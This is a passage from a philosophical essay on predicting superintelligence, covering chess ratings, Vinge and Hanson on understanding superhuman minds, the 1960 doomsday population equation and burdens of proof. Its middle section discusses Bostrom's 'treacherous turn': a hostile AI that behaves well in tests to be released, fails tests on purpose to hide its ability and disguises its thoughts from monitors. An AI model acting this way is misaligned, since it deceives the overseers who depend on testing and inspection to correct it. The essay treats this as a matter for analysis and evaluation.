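With equal ratings, the formula gives an expected score of 0.5. A 400-point advantage gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and an 800-point advantage gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A score of 91 points in 100 games could consist of 86 wins, 10 draws and 4 losses. The formula uses only the two ratings, so someone who can't play chess could make the forecast. As the gap widens, the weaker player typically foresees fewer of the moves but can be more certain of the result.

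A more capable mind is unpredictable in a different way from a random process. Yudkowsky imagined estimating, for every chess position, how likely Kasparov is to make each legal move, then having a computer pick its moves at random with those probabilities. In any position, his forecast of the next move would be the same for both players. Yet he would easily beat the computer and expect to lose to Kasparov, because Kasparov chooses his moves to win. A move that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer makes it, but if Kasparov makes it, he has probably seen something Yudkowsky missed.

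In another of his examples, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns, but he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city. The same kind of forecast works for a thermostat, which has no intelligence. Someone who sets it to 20 degrees can predict tomorrow's room temperature but not when the heating will switch on. The method works for anything that reliably corrects itself towards a known target.

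Predicting what a more capable mind will bring about requires knowing its goal. Suppose a player has an 800-point rating advantage, which gives her an expected score of 0.99 if she tries to win. If there is an even chance that someone has bribed her to lose, which she can do by resigning, her expected score falls to 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.495. A forecaster can no longer predict the result with confidence, even though her estimate of the player's skill has not changed. Similarly, if people know that a machine is superintelligent but not what it wants, they can predict that it will probably succeed, but not what the world will then be like.

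Bostrom tried to fill this gap in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He reasoned that people would create the first superintelligence and so could influence its values. Forecasters could therefore list the values its likely creators might hold, and predict that the world would settle into whatever state best satisfied one of them. He acknowledged that a serious mistake could give the machine values nobody intended, and that knowing its values might not be enough to predict the outcome. For instance, it could be very hard to work out what arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure.

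Bostrom later proposed a forecast that needs less information about the goal. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, a paper on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the law lecturer John Danaher (2015) reports Bostrom's view that machines with very different final goals would probably pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources. Similarly, a chess player who doesn't know her opponent's plan can expect him to want to keep his queen. This restores some foresight, though more about what a machine would acquire than about how it would use it.

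Chess forecasts also depend on fixed rules. Both players know every legal move, and every finished game is a win, a draw or a loss. A weaker player may not foresee her opponent's next move, but she already knows every kind of move it could be. Outside chess, nobody has a complete list of possible actions. A superintelligence might use a physical effect that no human has discovered, and Popper said people could not anticipate new knowledge of this sort.

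How much skill matters in a game depends on the rules. Any careful adult can draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent, and no amount of intelligence helps in guessing a fair coin toss. Starting positions matter too, since a much stronger chess player may lose if they begin without a queen. So a forecaster who predicts that a superintelligence would get its way against people needs some reason to think that the contest would reward skill as chess does, and that the machine would not start too far behind. Skill ratings are also calculated from past games, so a machine that has not yet competed with anyone has no rating.

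### The goldfish

Vinge's comparison of people to goldfish implies that people could not fill in the missing goals and abilities by understanding what kind of mind they were dealing with.

Hanson thought this comparison assumed that minds stand on a single ladder and that no creature can understand one much higher up. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they apparently cannot think abstractly. Humans can use general language to state and work through an enormous range of claims. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between such general systems and much more restricted ones. Even a very stupid computer program can take in almost anything if people explain it in enough detail. Understanding the most capable new minds might require concepts that nobody has yet, but Hanson saw little reason to think that humans could not develop those concepts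 or have someone explain them. He added that groups of people already understand and manage things too complex for any one member.

Hanson's argument has a solid basis in computer science. A general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. But a prediction is useful only if it arrives in time. If a machine performs a billion simple operations per second and a person checks them by hand at one per second, the person would need about 32 years to follow one second of the machine's work. That person could understand every step and still never predict anything in time. Hanson would do better to rely on summaries, and he claimed only that people could understand the "general nature" of other minds. For example, someone can know that a chess program searches for winning lines without retracing the search.

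Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the 1998 discussion, raised another objection to the comparison with lower animals. He wrote that insects probably don't understand anything, but their instincts contain a model of the world that works fairly well on humans. A butterfly flees from large animals, which helps it escape a person with a net. Fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside people without knowing what people think. Finney concluded that humans might predict some simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding them. This is plausible, but insects acquired their instincts over many generations in which those with worse instincts died, and people would have no such history with the first superintelligence.

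Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer. He offered several points in support of his intuition, but apologised that some depended on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like. In particular, he relied on analogies with distributed systems, in which many computers work together. As before, he had to assume something about such minds to argue that they are unknowable.

Vinge's 1996 scenario has the same difficulty. He wrote that the post-human world was in a sense "beyond human knowing", but then explained it in terms that are easy enough to follow, by comparing it with bacteria and business corporations. Bacteria exchange genes across very different types, so the losers of a competition can still contribute to later solutions. Corporations change size and compete largely through knowledge, which can outlast the firm that produced it. Vinge expected superhuman minds to combine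 and divide in a similar way, though he may have been quite wrong.

Hanson has the better argument about the general nature of superhuman minds, but it gives forecasters less than they need. Someone could learn that a mind consists of thousands of parts that merge and separate and still have no idea what it wants.

### Learning a machine's aims from its behaviour

People usually find out what others want by watching what they do. Danaher argued that Bostrom had made this surprisingly difficult to do with a superintelligence, using a move familiar from the philosophy of religion. Danaher was sympathetic to Bostrom and said he wanted to "debug" the argument. He was not repeating the charge that belief in the singularity is a kind of faith.

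The religious version starts from the problem of evil. An all-powerful and perfectly good God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. The philosopher William Rowe described a deer suffering in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. He argued that this suffering doesn't seem to serve any greater good, so it probably doesn't, and that this is evidence against God's existence. Sceptical theists reject the step from "doesn't seem to" to "probably doesn't". They hold that humans have no good reason to think the goods and evils they know of are representative of all there are, so God might have reasons that people cannot grasp.

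Bostrom considered a machine whose aims would be disastrous for people. Critics suggested keeping the machine in a closed test environment, or "box", and releasing it only after it had behaved well in many trials. Bostrom replied that a hostile machine might behave well so that its makers would release it, and turn on them once they could no longer stop it. He called this the "treacherous turn". The machine might also fail difficult tests on purpose to hide how capable it was, or let its programmers shut it down if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals.

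Danaher argued that sceptical theists and Bostrom both defend a belief about a vastly superior mind by rejecting an inference from how things seem to how they are. Sceptical theists say we can't infer that suffering is pointless from the fact that it seems so, and Bostrom says we can't infer that an AI is good from the fact that it seems to behave well. Critics of sceptical theism say that it proves too much. A sceptical theist who finds an injured child tied to a tree should apparently have no idea whether to help, since the child's suffering might serve some greater good.

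Danaher thought that the treacherous turn might have comparable costs, although only for beliefs about AI. If a machine can hide its intelligence as well as Bostrom supposed, then perhaps one already had. Danaher's examples were Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson, a question-answering system that had won a television quiz. He saw two ways to respond:

- The conclusion is absurd, so Bostrom should give up or revise the idea of a treacherous turn. People should go on testing machines carefully and trusting the results, just as they trust the sun to rise tomorrow although David Hume showed that past sunrises don't prove it.
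- The conclusion is correct, and people should worry even more than Bostrom did. They should stop all AI research and hope that no existing machine has already made the turn.

He declined to choose between them. He wanted participants in the debate to settle how likely a scenario must be before it counts, instead of treating bare possibilities as serious threats.

The researcher Kaj Sotala objected that Danaher's example was unfair to Bostrom, because people knew a lot about how the AI systems of that time worked and so could be confident that none was secretly plotting. In a summary of the paper for IEET, a technology ethics institute, Danaher agreed that he had pushed the point too far, but he still thought that people would not know what to look for as machines became more capable.

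Sotala's objection applies beyond this example, because engineers can examine how a machine works and what they trained it to do, as well as how it behaves. Bostrom had anticipated this and argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine might suspect that people were monitoring its thoughts and disguise them. But the machine would have to form that suspicion before acting on it, so there would be at least a short period in which inspectors might catch it. Bostrom accepted that such a period might exist but thought the machine could end it quickly.

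The comparison with Hume also fails in an important respect. Hume's doubt applies equally to every inference from past to future, whereas Bostrom gave a specific reason to distrust the tests, which is that the machine may know about them and gain something by passing. Someone who trusts induction can still doubt, for a similar reason, that a restaurant found spotless at an announced inspection will be spotless a week later.

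How much engineers can learn from the tests depends on how often a hostile machine would fail them. Suppose they build 1,000 machines, of which 900 are friendly and 100 are hostile, and give each one 60 tests. Friendly machines always pass. If hostile machines always pass too, 10 percent of the machines that pass every test are hostile, and the engineers have learned nothing about which ones they are. But if a hostile machine has a 5 percent chance of failing each test, independently of the others, its chance of passing all 60 is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent. About 5 of the 100 hostile machines would then pass every test, making up about 0.5 percent of all the machines that did.

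The engineers can't tell from a run of passes which of these two situations they are in. They could estimate the tests' failure rate separately by giving some machines a hidden aim and counting how often the tests miss it. But the result might not apply to a much more capable machine, or to one that could hide its aim from all 60 tests with the same method.

Bostrom's position can become incoherent if taken too far. Danaher supported the more alarming of his two responses by saying that people "really have no idea how a superintelligence might reason". If that were literally true, nobody could predict that a superintelligence would gather resources or deceive its makers, since those are predictions about how it would reason. Critics have found the same fault in sceptical theism. Danaher cites the philosopher Rob Lovering, who argued that sceptical theism undermines every argument for God's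 existence, because each depends on a claim about what God would do. Complete ignorance might still be a reason for caution, but someone who claims to be completely ignorant cannot also say that disaster is likely.

The treacherous turn requires only that a machine with hostile aims understand its situation well enough to see that behaving well would serve those aims. It does not assume that we know nothing about such a machine. Like Yudkowsky's forecast about Kasparov, it is a coherent prediction of an outcome from a goal. It is hard to test, because people would expect good behaviour from both a friendly machine and a competent hostile one. Bad behaviour is more informative, because a friendly machine would have little reason to fake hostility. If engineers caught a machine secretly working against them, they would have good evidence that something was wrong with its aims.

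## Growth equations that reach infinity on a finite date

Some descriptions of the singularity require a quantity to become infinite, though Vinge's does not. They use a growth equation with a finite-time singularity, a date at which the equation gives an infinite value. The mathematics is sound, but no real quantity can follow such an equation all the way to that date. The best-known attempt to apply one to the real world was a forecast that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026.

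### Three kinds of growth

Let *x* be the level of some technology, with *x* = 1 at the start, and suppose that it grows according to the equation

d*x*/d*t* = *k* · *x*^(1+*a*).

The left side is the speed at which *x* rises. Dividing both sides by *x* gives the percentage growth rate, *k* · *x*^*a*. If *k* is 0.5 a year, the technology starts out improving by 50 percent a year. As the technology improves, that rate falls if *a* is negative, stays at 50 percent if *a* is zero (exponential growth), and rises if *a* is positive (hyperbolic growth).

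To solve the equation when *a* is not zero, divide both sides by *x*^(1+*a*) and integrate. This gives *x*^(−*a*) = 1 − *akt*, so

*x* = (1 − *akt*)^(−1/*a*).

| Year | *a* = −0.5: (1 + 0.25*t*)² | *a* = 0: e^(0.5*t*) | *a* = 0.5: (1 − 0.25*t*)^(−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

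After one year the three curves are still close together. In year 4 the hyperbolic formula divides by zero.

When *a* is 0.5, the first doubling takes 1.17 years, the second takes 0.83 years, and each later one takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 4 years. When *a* is zero, every doubling takes 1.39 years, so infinitely many would take forever.

Any positive *a*, however small, makes the solution infinite at *t* = 1/(*ak*). If *a* is 0.01, this happens in year 200. But in year 4 the solution is 7.5, compared with 7.4 for the exponential curve, and few measurements of technology are precise enough to tell these apart. So a few years of data can fit both an equation that becomes infinite and one that never does.

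### The speed explosion

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of machine learning, argued in 1985 that machines doing AI research could reach an "infinity point". Yudkowsky gave a simpler version in 1996. Suppose that human designers double the speed of computers every two years, and that computers which think at human speed then take over the design work. They double their own speed in two years. They can then do two years' worth of work in one year, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4 years, at which point the speed is infinite. This is the equation above with *a* = 1 and *k* = 0.25.

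The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of design work, and that nothing else takes time. Moore's law does not show this. Chip speeds kept doubling while the industry hired more and more researchers, which suggests that later doublings took more work than earlier ones.

The size of that increase makes an enormous difference:

| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the cycles in years | Time for 20 doublings | Infinite? |
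|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, ... | 4 years | In year 4 |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.125, ... | 8 years | In year 8 |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, ... | 40 years | Never |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, ... | about 13,300 years | Never |

When the work doubles each cycle, the machines' extra speed exactly offsets the added work, and growth is exponential. If the work more than doubles, each cycle takes longer than the last, even though the machines keep getting faster.

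### The population forecast

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They began with fruit flies in a milk bottle. As the flies multiply, they compete for food, so growth slows and the population levels off. The three researchers supposed that because humans can talk to each other and cooperate, a larger human population might find better ways to feed and protect itself, and so grow at a higher percentage rate.

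They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The result was

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. This is almost exactly a hyperbola, and in the notation used above *a* is about 1.01, nearly the same as in the speed explosion. The typical gap between the formula and the estimates was about 7 percent. The authors also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30, so the evidence seemed to be closing in on a date. People would not starve, they wrote, but would be "squeezed to death".

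The formula also gives absurd results for the distant past. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" points out that the formula puts the population at one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The exact day was a joke. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who noted that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the date had an error margin of five and a half years either way. The forecast is wrong even with that margin. If doomsday is moved to the latest date the margin allows, in 2032, and the other numbers stay the same, the formula still gives about 33 billion people for November 2026. The world had around 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

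These are the formula's values at the start of each year, next to rounded estimates of the real population:

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4.0 billion |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.6 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

The real population was ahead of the forecast for more than thirty years. The systems theorist Stuart Umpleby titled his 1987 *Science* article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms found it still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday. *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), by the historian Alan MacEachern in Mapping Ignorance, dates the start of the shortfall to around 1993. The actual and forecast populations crossed at about then, so whether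 Willms or MacEachern is right depends on small differences between population estimates.

The growth rate had started to fall much earlier. According to WATTBA's *Doomsday* (2026), it peaked around 1963 at a little over 2 percent a year. The formula required only 1.6 percent that year, so the population had moved ahead of the forecast and took decades to fall behind it. By 1993 the formula required 2.9 percent, a rate the world has never reached. In 1987 the forecast still looked good if one compared only the totals, although growth had been slowing for more than twenty years.

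Growth slowed because people had smaller families. The mathematician Sarah Hart's *News just in* (2026), written the day before the supposed doomsday, gives an average of five children per woman in 1960 and 2.2 now. The population took 48 years to double from 4 billion to 8 billion, but under the formula it would have taken only 23. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reported in September that humanity was probably already having too few children to replace itself.

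Cohen objected that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation but unfair to the paper, which ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. The paper calculates that the mechanism would have to cut the average family to just over two children. Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster. Rocha says the forecast was tongue-in-cheek and partly meant to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that can regulate itself.

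Within weeks of the equation's publication, one reader saw where it might fail. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, describes a letter that a pregnant woman in Nova Scotia sent to von Foerster that November. She wrote that if women could have only the children they wanted, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated". The equation tied the number of children women have to population size, but her letter suggested that women would change that number if they could. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with her.

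### What an infinity in an equation means

The infinite population follows correctly from the equation. But there can't be infinitely many people, so the equation must stop describing the world before the date it gives, though the calculation does not show how long before.

Facts from outside the formula can set a latest possible date for its failure. If every girl and woman of any age had one baby a year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 50 percent a year. The formula requires faster growth than that from late 2024, so it had to fail by then whatever people chose to do. A limit based on space would have come much later, because the formula does not give one person for every square metre of land until about 11 hours before doomsday. The real growth rate began to fall 63 years before doomsday, and nobody could have predicted that from either calculation.

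The formula also gives no usable result for the period after its infinity. The hyperbolic curve in the first table returns to 16 in year 5, but this value is meaningless because it comes from squaring a negative number. Demographers had no difficulty forecasting the world's population for 14 November 2026, because they counted births and deaths instead of extending the hyperbola. A singularity in one equation is therefore not evidence of a prediction horizon for people who can use a different equation.

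A forecast with an impossible endpoint can still be useful for earlier dates. The 1960 formula predicted an infinite population in 2026, but it stayed within about 12 percent of the real population until 2000. Someone who rejected it in 1960 because of that endpoint would have discarded a reasonable forecast for the next forty years.

### What physical limits leave standing

Chalmers's argument, like Vinge's, does not require growth to reach infinity. He accepted that there might be limits to how fast or intelligent a machine could be, and his version of the explosion requires only that these limits be far above the human level.

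The physical objection to a literal infinity is correct. A machine can't be infinitely fast because signals can't travel faster than light, ordinary computation gives off heat that the machine has to get rid of, and the machine can reach only a finite amount of matter and energy in a finite time.

But these limits may be very high. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, and light travels 2.5 million times faster. So the speed of light alone does not rule out a brain-sized machine that thinks a million times faster than a person and does a year's worth of human thinking in 32 seconds, although this is no evidence that anyone can build one.

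A millionfold speed-up is about 20 doublings. In Yudkowsky's series, the twentieth doubling ends about two minutes before the four years are up. If physics stopped the process there, it would never reach infinity, but the forecast would still include a millionfold speed-up within four years, which is nearly everything that made it alarming.

Manufacturing delays would limit growth before the speed of light did. Suppose each doubling also requires a month to make the new chips, which faster thinking can't shorten. Later doublings would then take just over a month each, so growth would become roughly exponential and the speed would never be infinite. Even so, the machines would finish 20 doublings in 5 years and 8 months. If each doubling instead took three times as much design work as the last, the same 20 doublings would take about 13,300 years. Proving that infinite speed is impossible therefore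 settles little about how fast the machines would improve. That depends on how quickly the design work grows, which critics and proponents can learn only by measuring the returns to research.

Distant physical limits are also poor evidence that growth will continue until it reaches them. Population growth slowed after 1963 because families had fewer children, even though the Earth had room for several times as many people and farmers went on to feed billions more. A proponent who shows that physics permits much faster machines still has to show that improvement will not slow for some other reason first.

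## How a burden of proof is assigned and met

Critics of the singularity say that proponents must show that machines will keep improving, and proponents reply that critics must show what would stop the improvement. Each side wants the other to bear the burden of proof, which is the duty to supply reasons for a claim, with the risk of losing the argument if those reasons fall short. The standard of proof is how strong the reasons must be to meet the burden. Both ideas come from law, where judges and legislators have set rules for them.

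### Burdens in court

American lawyers distinguish two burdens of proof. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence at a given point in a case. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The two can fall on different parties, and *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a legal textbook's summary, gives self-defence as an example. In some jurisdictions the accused must first produce evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution must then persuade the jury that the accused did not act in self-defence.

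The burden of persuasion can decide a case when the evidence is evenly balanced, as the U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, challenged the education plan that a Maryland school district had offered him. The statute did not specify which side bore the burden. An administrative law judge thought the evidence was close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge found the evidence exactly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because the party asking for relief normally bears it, but noted that very few cases are so evenly balanced.

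In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court decided which standard of proof an employer must meet to show that its sales representatives are exempt from overtime pay. The law already placed the burden of proof on the employer, a food distributor. The lower courts had demanded "clear and convincing evidence", but the justices required only a preponderance of the evidence, which means that the claim is more likely true than not. This is the usual standard in civil cases, and it divides the risk of error roughly equally between the two sides. Courts demand stronger proof when the consequences are graver. The government needs clear and convincing evidence to take away someone's citizenship, and a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

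### Debate without a judge

The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore thought that burdens work much the same way outside court. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) discusses his example. One man wants an investor to put money into his property, and a second man wants her not to. If she remains in doubt, she keeps her money, so the first man bears what Wigmore called the risk of nonpersuasion. The second man can't relax completely, because he doesn't know how little it would take to persuade her.

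This example works because the investor has a decision to make, and everyone knows what she will do if she is unsure. Someone who wonders whether there will be an intelligence explosion need not decide anything. She can simply think it fairly likely or rather unlikely. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford complained in 2007 of a "hasty transference" of the legal idea to ordinary conversation. They thought a burden of proof made most sense where a person should act once her conviction passes a certain level.

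Walton and Macagno reply that arguments outside court also need an overall thesis, because without one, nobody could tell which remarks are relevant. They distinguish a global burden, which lasts for the whole discussion, from local burdens that arise along the way. For example, a proponent of the singularity may have the global burden of showing that an intelligence explosion is likely. If a critic answers that chips will stop improving in 2035, the critic takes on a local burden to support that date.

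They accept that people often start arguing without agreeing on a thesis or a standard of proof. Their reply shows why such an agreement would be useful, but not where the burden lies when people haven't made one. In a 1998 exchange, Hanson and Vinge concentrated on different claims of Vinge's, and nobody had the authority to decide which one was the thesis.

*Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) raises a more basic objection, that courts do not mainly aim at truth. New Zealand police once found marijuana in the pocket of Chris Fowlie, who led a campaign to reform the marijuana laws. The judge dismissed the charge because the search was unreasonable, although nobody could doubt what the police had found. Similarly, a court that presumes a defendant innocent acts as if he were innocent without believing it, because its judges would rather free many guilty people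 than jail an innocent one. Dare and Kingsbury think that when people only want to know what is true, "the burden of proof is on all of us alike", with a few exceptions.

*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) distinguishes the duty to have good enough evidence for what one believes from the duty to present that evidence in a discussion. When only truth is at stake, the first duty is equally heavy for everyone. The second often falls on one side, because time is short and there is no point in repeating arguments that everyone knows. This is why nobody has to defend the statement that dinosaurs are extinct, while anyone who denies it is expected to give an argument. Similarly, a chairman might reasonably ask the proponent of a singularity to speak first, but that would not entitle the critic to believe the opposite without any reason.

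### Four rules for placing the burden

When there is no judge to assign the burden of proof, people usually appeal to a rule. The simplest rule is that whoever asserts something must prove it, while whoever denies it need not, but the same view can be worded as an assertion or a denial. "Machines will one day start an intelligence explosion" is an assertion, and so is its denial, "Every attempt to have machines improve machines will stop short of an explosion".

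Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, give a case in which the rule that whoever asserts a claim must prove it puts the burden on the wrong side. Historians assert that the Nazis used the gas Zyklon B in concentration camps, and Holocaust deniers deny it. The deniers bear the burden because historians supplied the evidence long ago. The rule is right only in that an assertion without reasons gives nobody else a reason to believe it, and the same is true of a denial.

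A second rule places the burden of proof on whoever disputes the accepted view. It would correctly place the burden on Holocaust deniers, but it can also keep a mistaken view in place. In the early 1980s doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. Two researchers in Australia, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, began reporting in 1983 that a bacterium was involved in the disease. As Dare and Kingsbury recount, the Australian Gastroenterology Society received 67 submissions for its meeting that year and turned down eight, including Marshall's. A controlled trial in 1988 clearly showed the bacterium's role, but the U.S. National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994.

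In the doctors' defense, a critic of this story pointed out that the existing drugs were very safe and healed about 95 percent of ulcers within weeks, while the first antibiotics had unpleasant side effects. That was a good reason to change the treatment slowly, but not a reason to doubt that the bacterium caused ulcers. Dare and Kingsbury conclude that an accepted view deserves an advantage only for the evidence its supporters have already collected. Its defenders have the same burden of proof as everyone else, and that evidence meets part of it.

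An accepted view of the future may be no more than what most people have assumed. Pigliucci and Boudry would consult the relevant experts, and for flying saucers they prefer astronomers to ufologists. The relevant experts on a singularity are harder to identify, because chip designers, economists and AI researchers each know about a different part of it.

The third rule is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan made it famous, and the philosopher David Thorstad has used it against the singularity. The rule is good if "extraordinary" means improbable given what people already know, but not if it only means strange, since plenty of true things are strange. Pigliucci and Boudry add that judgments about what is extraordinary have to rest on shared background knowledge. Otherwise a ufologist could call alien visits ordinary and so demand only ordinary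 evidence for them.

Detail makes a claim less probable, because it adds ways to be wrong. The prediction "A superintelligence will emerge from a computer network by 2040" could be wrong about the date or the network even if somebody builds a superintelligence. Under the third rule, a proponent who gives a date and a route therefore needs better evidence than one who gives neither.

The fourth rule is that being hard to refute doesn't make a claim more credible. It comes from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1952 imagined someone claiming that a china teapot orbits the Sun between Earth and Mars. If the teapot were too small for any telescope to find, nobody could disprove the claim, but we still wouldn't need to take it seriously. Russell was writing about religion, and people have since used the teapot to argue against many other beliefs.

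Russell's teapot is unlikely because people know where teapots come from and know of no way for one to have reached an orbit between Earth and Mars. If a space agency announced that an astronaut had thrown one overboard on the way to Mars, the teapot would become fairly likely, even though telescopes still could not find it. Other unrefuted claims may therefore be more likely than the teapot, and someone who compares the singularity to it has to show that there is equally little reason to expect the singularity. I. J. Good offered an argument for an intelligence explosion, though it may be a bad one, while nobody has offered an argument for the teapot.

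### Arguments from ignorance

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is true because nobody has refuted it, or false because nobody has proved it. Senator Joseph McCarthy used the first kind when he accused an American of Communist sympathies because there was nothing in the files "to disprove Communist connections". *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance* gives a commercial example, in which a manufacturer declares a pesticide safe because a critic has no evidence that it isn't. The second kind also fails, because a claim can be true before anyone has proved it. In 1983, for example, nobody had proved that bacteria cause ulcers.

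Neither a proponent nor a critic of the singularity can establish their view by pointing out that nobody has disproved it. But some arguments from ignorance are good. For example, a biologist who discovers a new species of beetle reasonably assumes that it uses DNA, although she has not checked. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, hold that the strength of such arguments depends on their content, and that probability theory can explain why.

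A failure to find evidence counts more heavily against a claim when people would probably have found evidence if the claim were true. Suppose researchers investigate 200 claims, half of them true. They have a 90 percent chance of finding evidence for each true claim and never find any for a false one. They will typically find nothing for 10 true claims and all 100 false ones. Only 10 of the 110 claims without evidence, or about 9 percent, are true, so the failure to find any is strong evidence against a claim. If the researchers had only a 10 percent chance of finding evidence for each true claim, they would typically find nothing for 90 true claims and all 100 false ones. A claim without evidence would then still have about a 47 percent chance of being true.

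Pigliucci and Boudry illustrate the same distinction with flying saucers and fossils. If alien spacecraft had been visiting Earth since the 1940s, somebody would probably have taken a good photograph by now. Gaps in the fossil record are much weaker evidence against evolution, because few animals leave fossils. Similarly, the lack of an intelligence explosion in the twentieth century is strong evidence against a prediction of one by 2000, but hardly any evidence against a prediction of one for 2040.

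### A burden in numbers

Probability can measure how far a piece of evidence goes towards meeting a burden of proof. The prior probability is how likely a claim is judged to be before that evidence is counted. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability of a claim from a prior of 1 percent to about 17 percent. Out of 10,000 claims with that prior, 100 are true and 9,900 are false. If the evidence turns up for 80 percent of the true claims and 4 percent of the false ones, which gives the ratio of 20, it turns up for 80 true claims and 396 false ones. So 80 of the 476 claims with such evidence are true, or about 17 percent.

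A shorter method uses odds. The prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/119, again about 17 percent.

This evidence made the claim about 17 times more probable, but the claim is still probably false. If the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, the proponent has not met the burden. Another piece of evidence just as strong would raise the odds to 400 to 99, a probability of 80 percent, provided that it is independent of the first. A second report based on the same measurements would not be independent.

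The result depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior probability | Probability after evidence with a ratio of 20 | Ratio needed to reach 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 999 |
| 1% | 17% | 99 |
| 10% | 69% | 9 |
| 50% | 95% | 1 |

The last column puts numbers on the third rule, that the less probable a claim is to begin with, the stronger the evidence it needs. The middle column shows how two people can agree completely about the evidence and still disagree about the claim. Someone who starts at 10 percent ends up believing it, and someone who starts at 1 percent does not. If they then argue about who has the burden of proof, they are disagreeing about their priors, and they would do better to discuss their reasons for them.

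Someone who gives a claim a prior probability of 1 percent gives its denial 99 percent, so a critic also holds a probability and can be asked to defend it. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi tried to exempt critics who call a claim unproved rather than disproved. In a 1987 passage quoted in *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?*, he wrote that such a critic, the true sceptic, has no burden of proof, but that a critic who says there is evidence against the claim does.

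Truzzi's distinction is fair when applied to what people say, but people who call a claim unproved often go on to act as if it were false. A government adviser who says nobody has proved superintelligence is coming, and then recommends spending nothing to prepare for it, is assuming it has a low probability, even if he never says so. Aijaz and colleagues hold that even someone who says nobody should take a view needs evidence for that.

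The critic does not have to refute every version of the claim. Pigliucci and Boudry call that a "mug's game", because believers can produce new cases faster than sceptics can investigate them. Even committed sceptics admit that they can't explain a small percentage of reported flying saucers. A critic can instead defend a low probability with general evidence, such as how often similar predictions came true. But he does need some such evidence, because the fact that he is unconvinced is not evidence about the claim.

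### Burdens for belief and burdens for action

Dare and Kingsbury describe a handyman who comes to clean the gutters of a two-storey house and finds that his ladder is too short. The owner offers his own. The handyman may well want some assurance that it is safe, and the owner has to provide it. If the owner can't, the handyman should stay on the ground, even if he thinks the ladder is probably fine.

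Aijaz and colleagues explain this by expected utility, the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. A fall would be far worse for the handyman than dirty gutters. They contrast him with a driver who is late for an appointment and comes to a fork in the road. A wrong turn would be equally bad either way, so the driver should take the road more likely to be right, and neither road has a special burden of proof.

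Someone who invites another person to climb his ladder bears the burden of showing that it is safe, because he is asking that person to take a risk. An AI company that tells the public its next machine will be safe is in a similar position, but a person who only forecasts that somebody will build such a machine is not. So even in one conversation, one person may have to show that superintelligence is coming and another that it would be safe.

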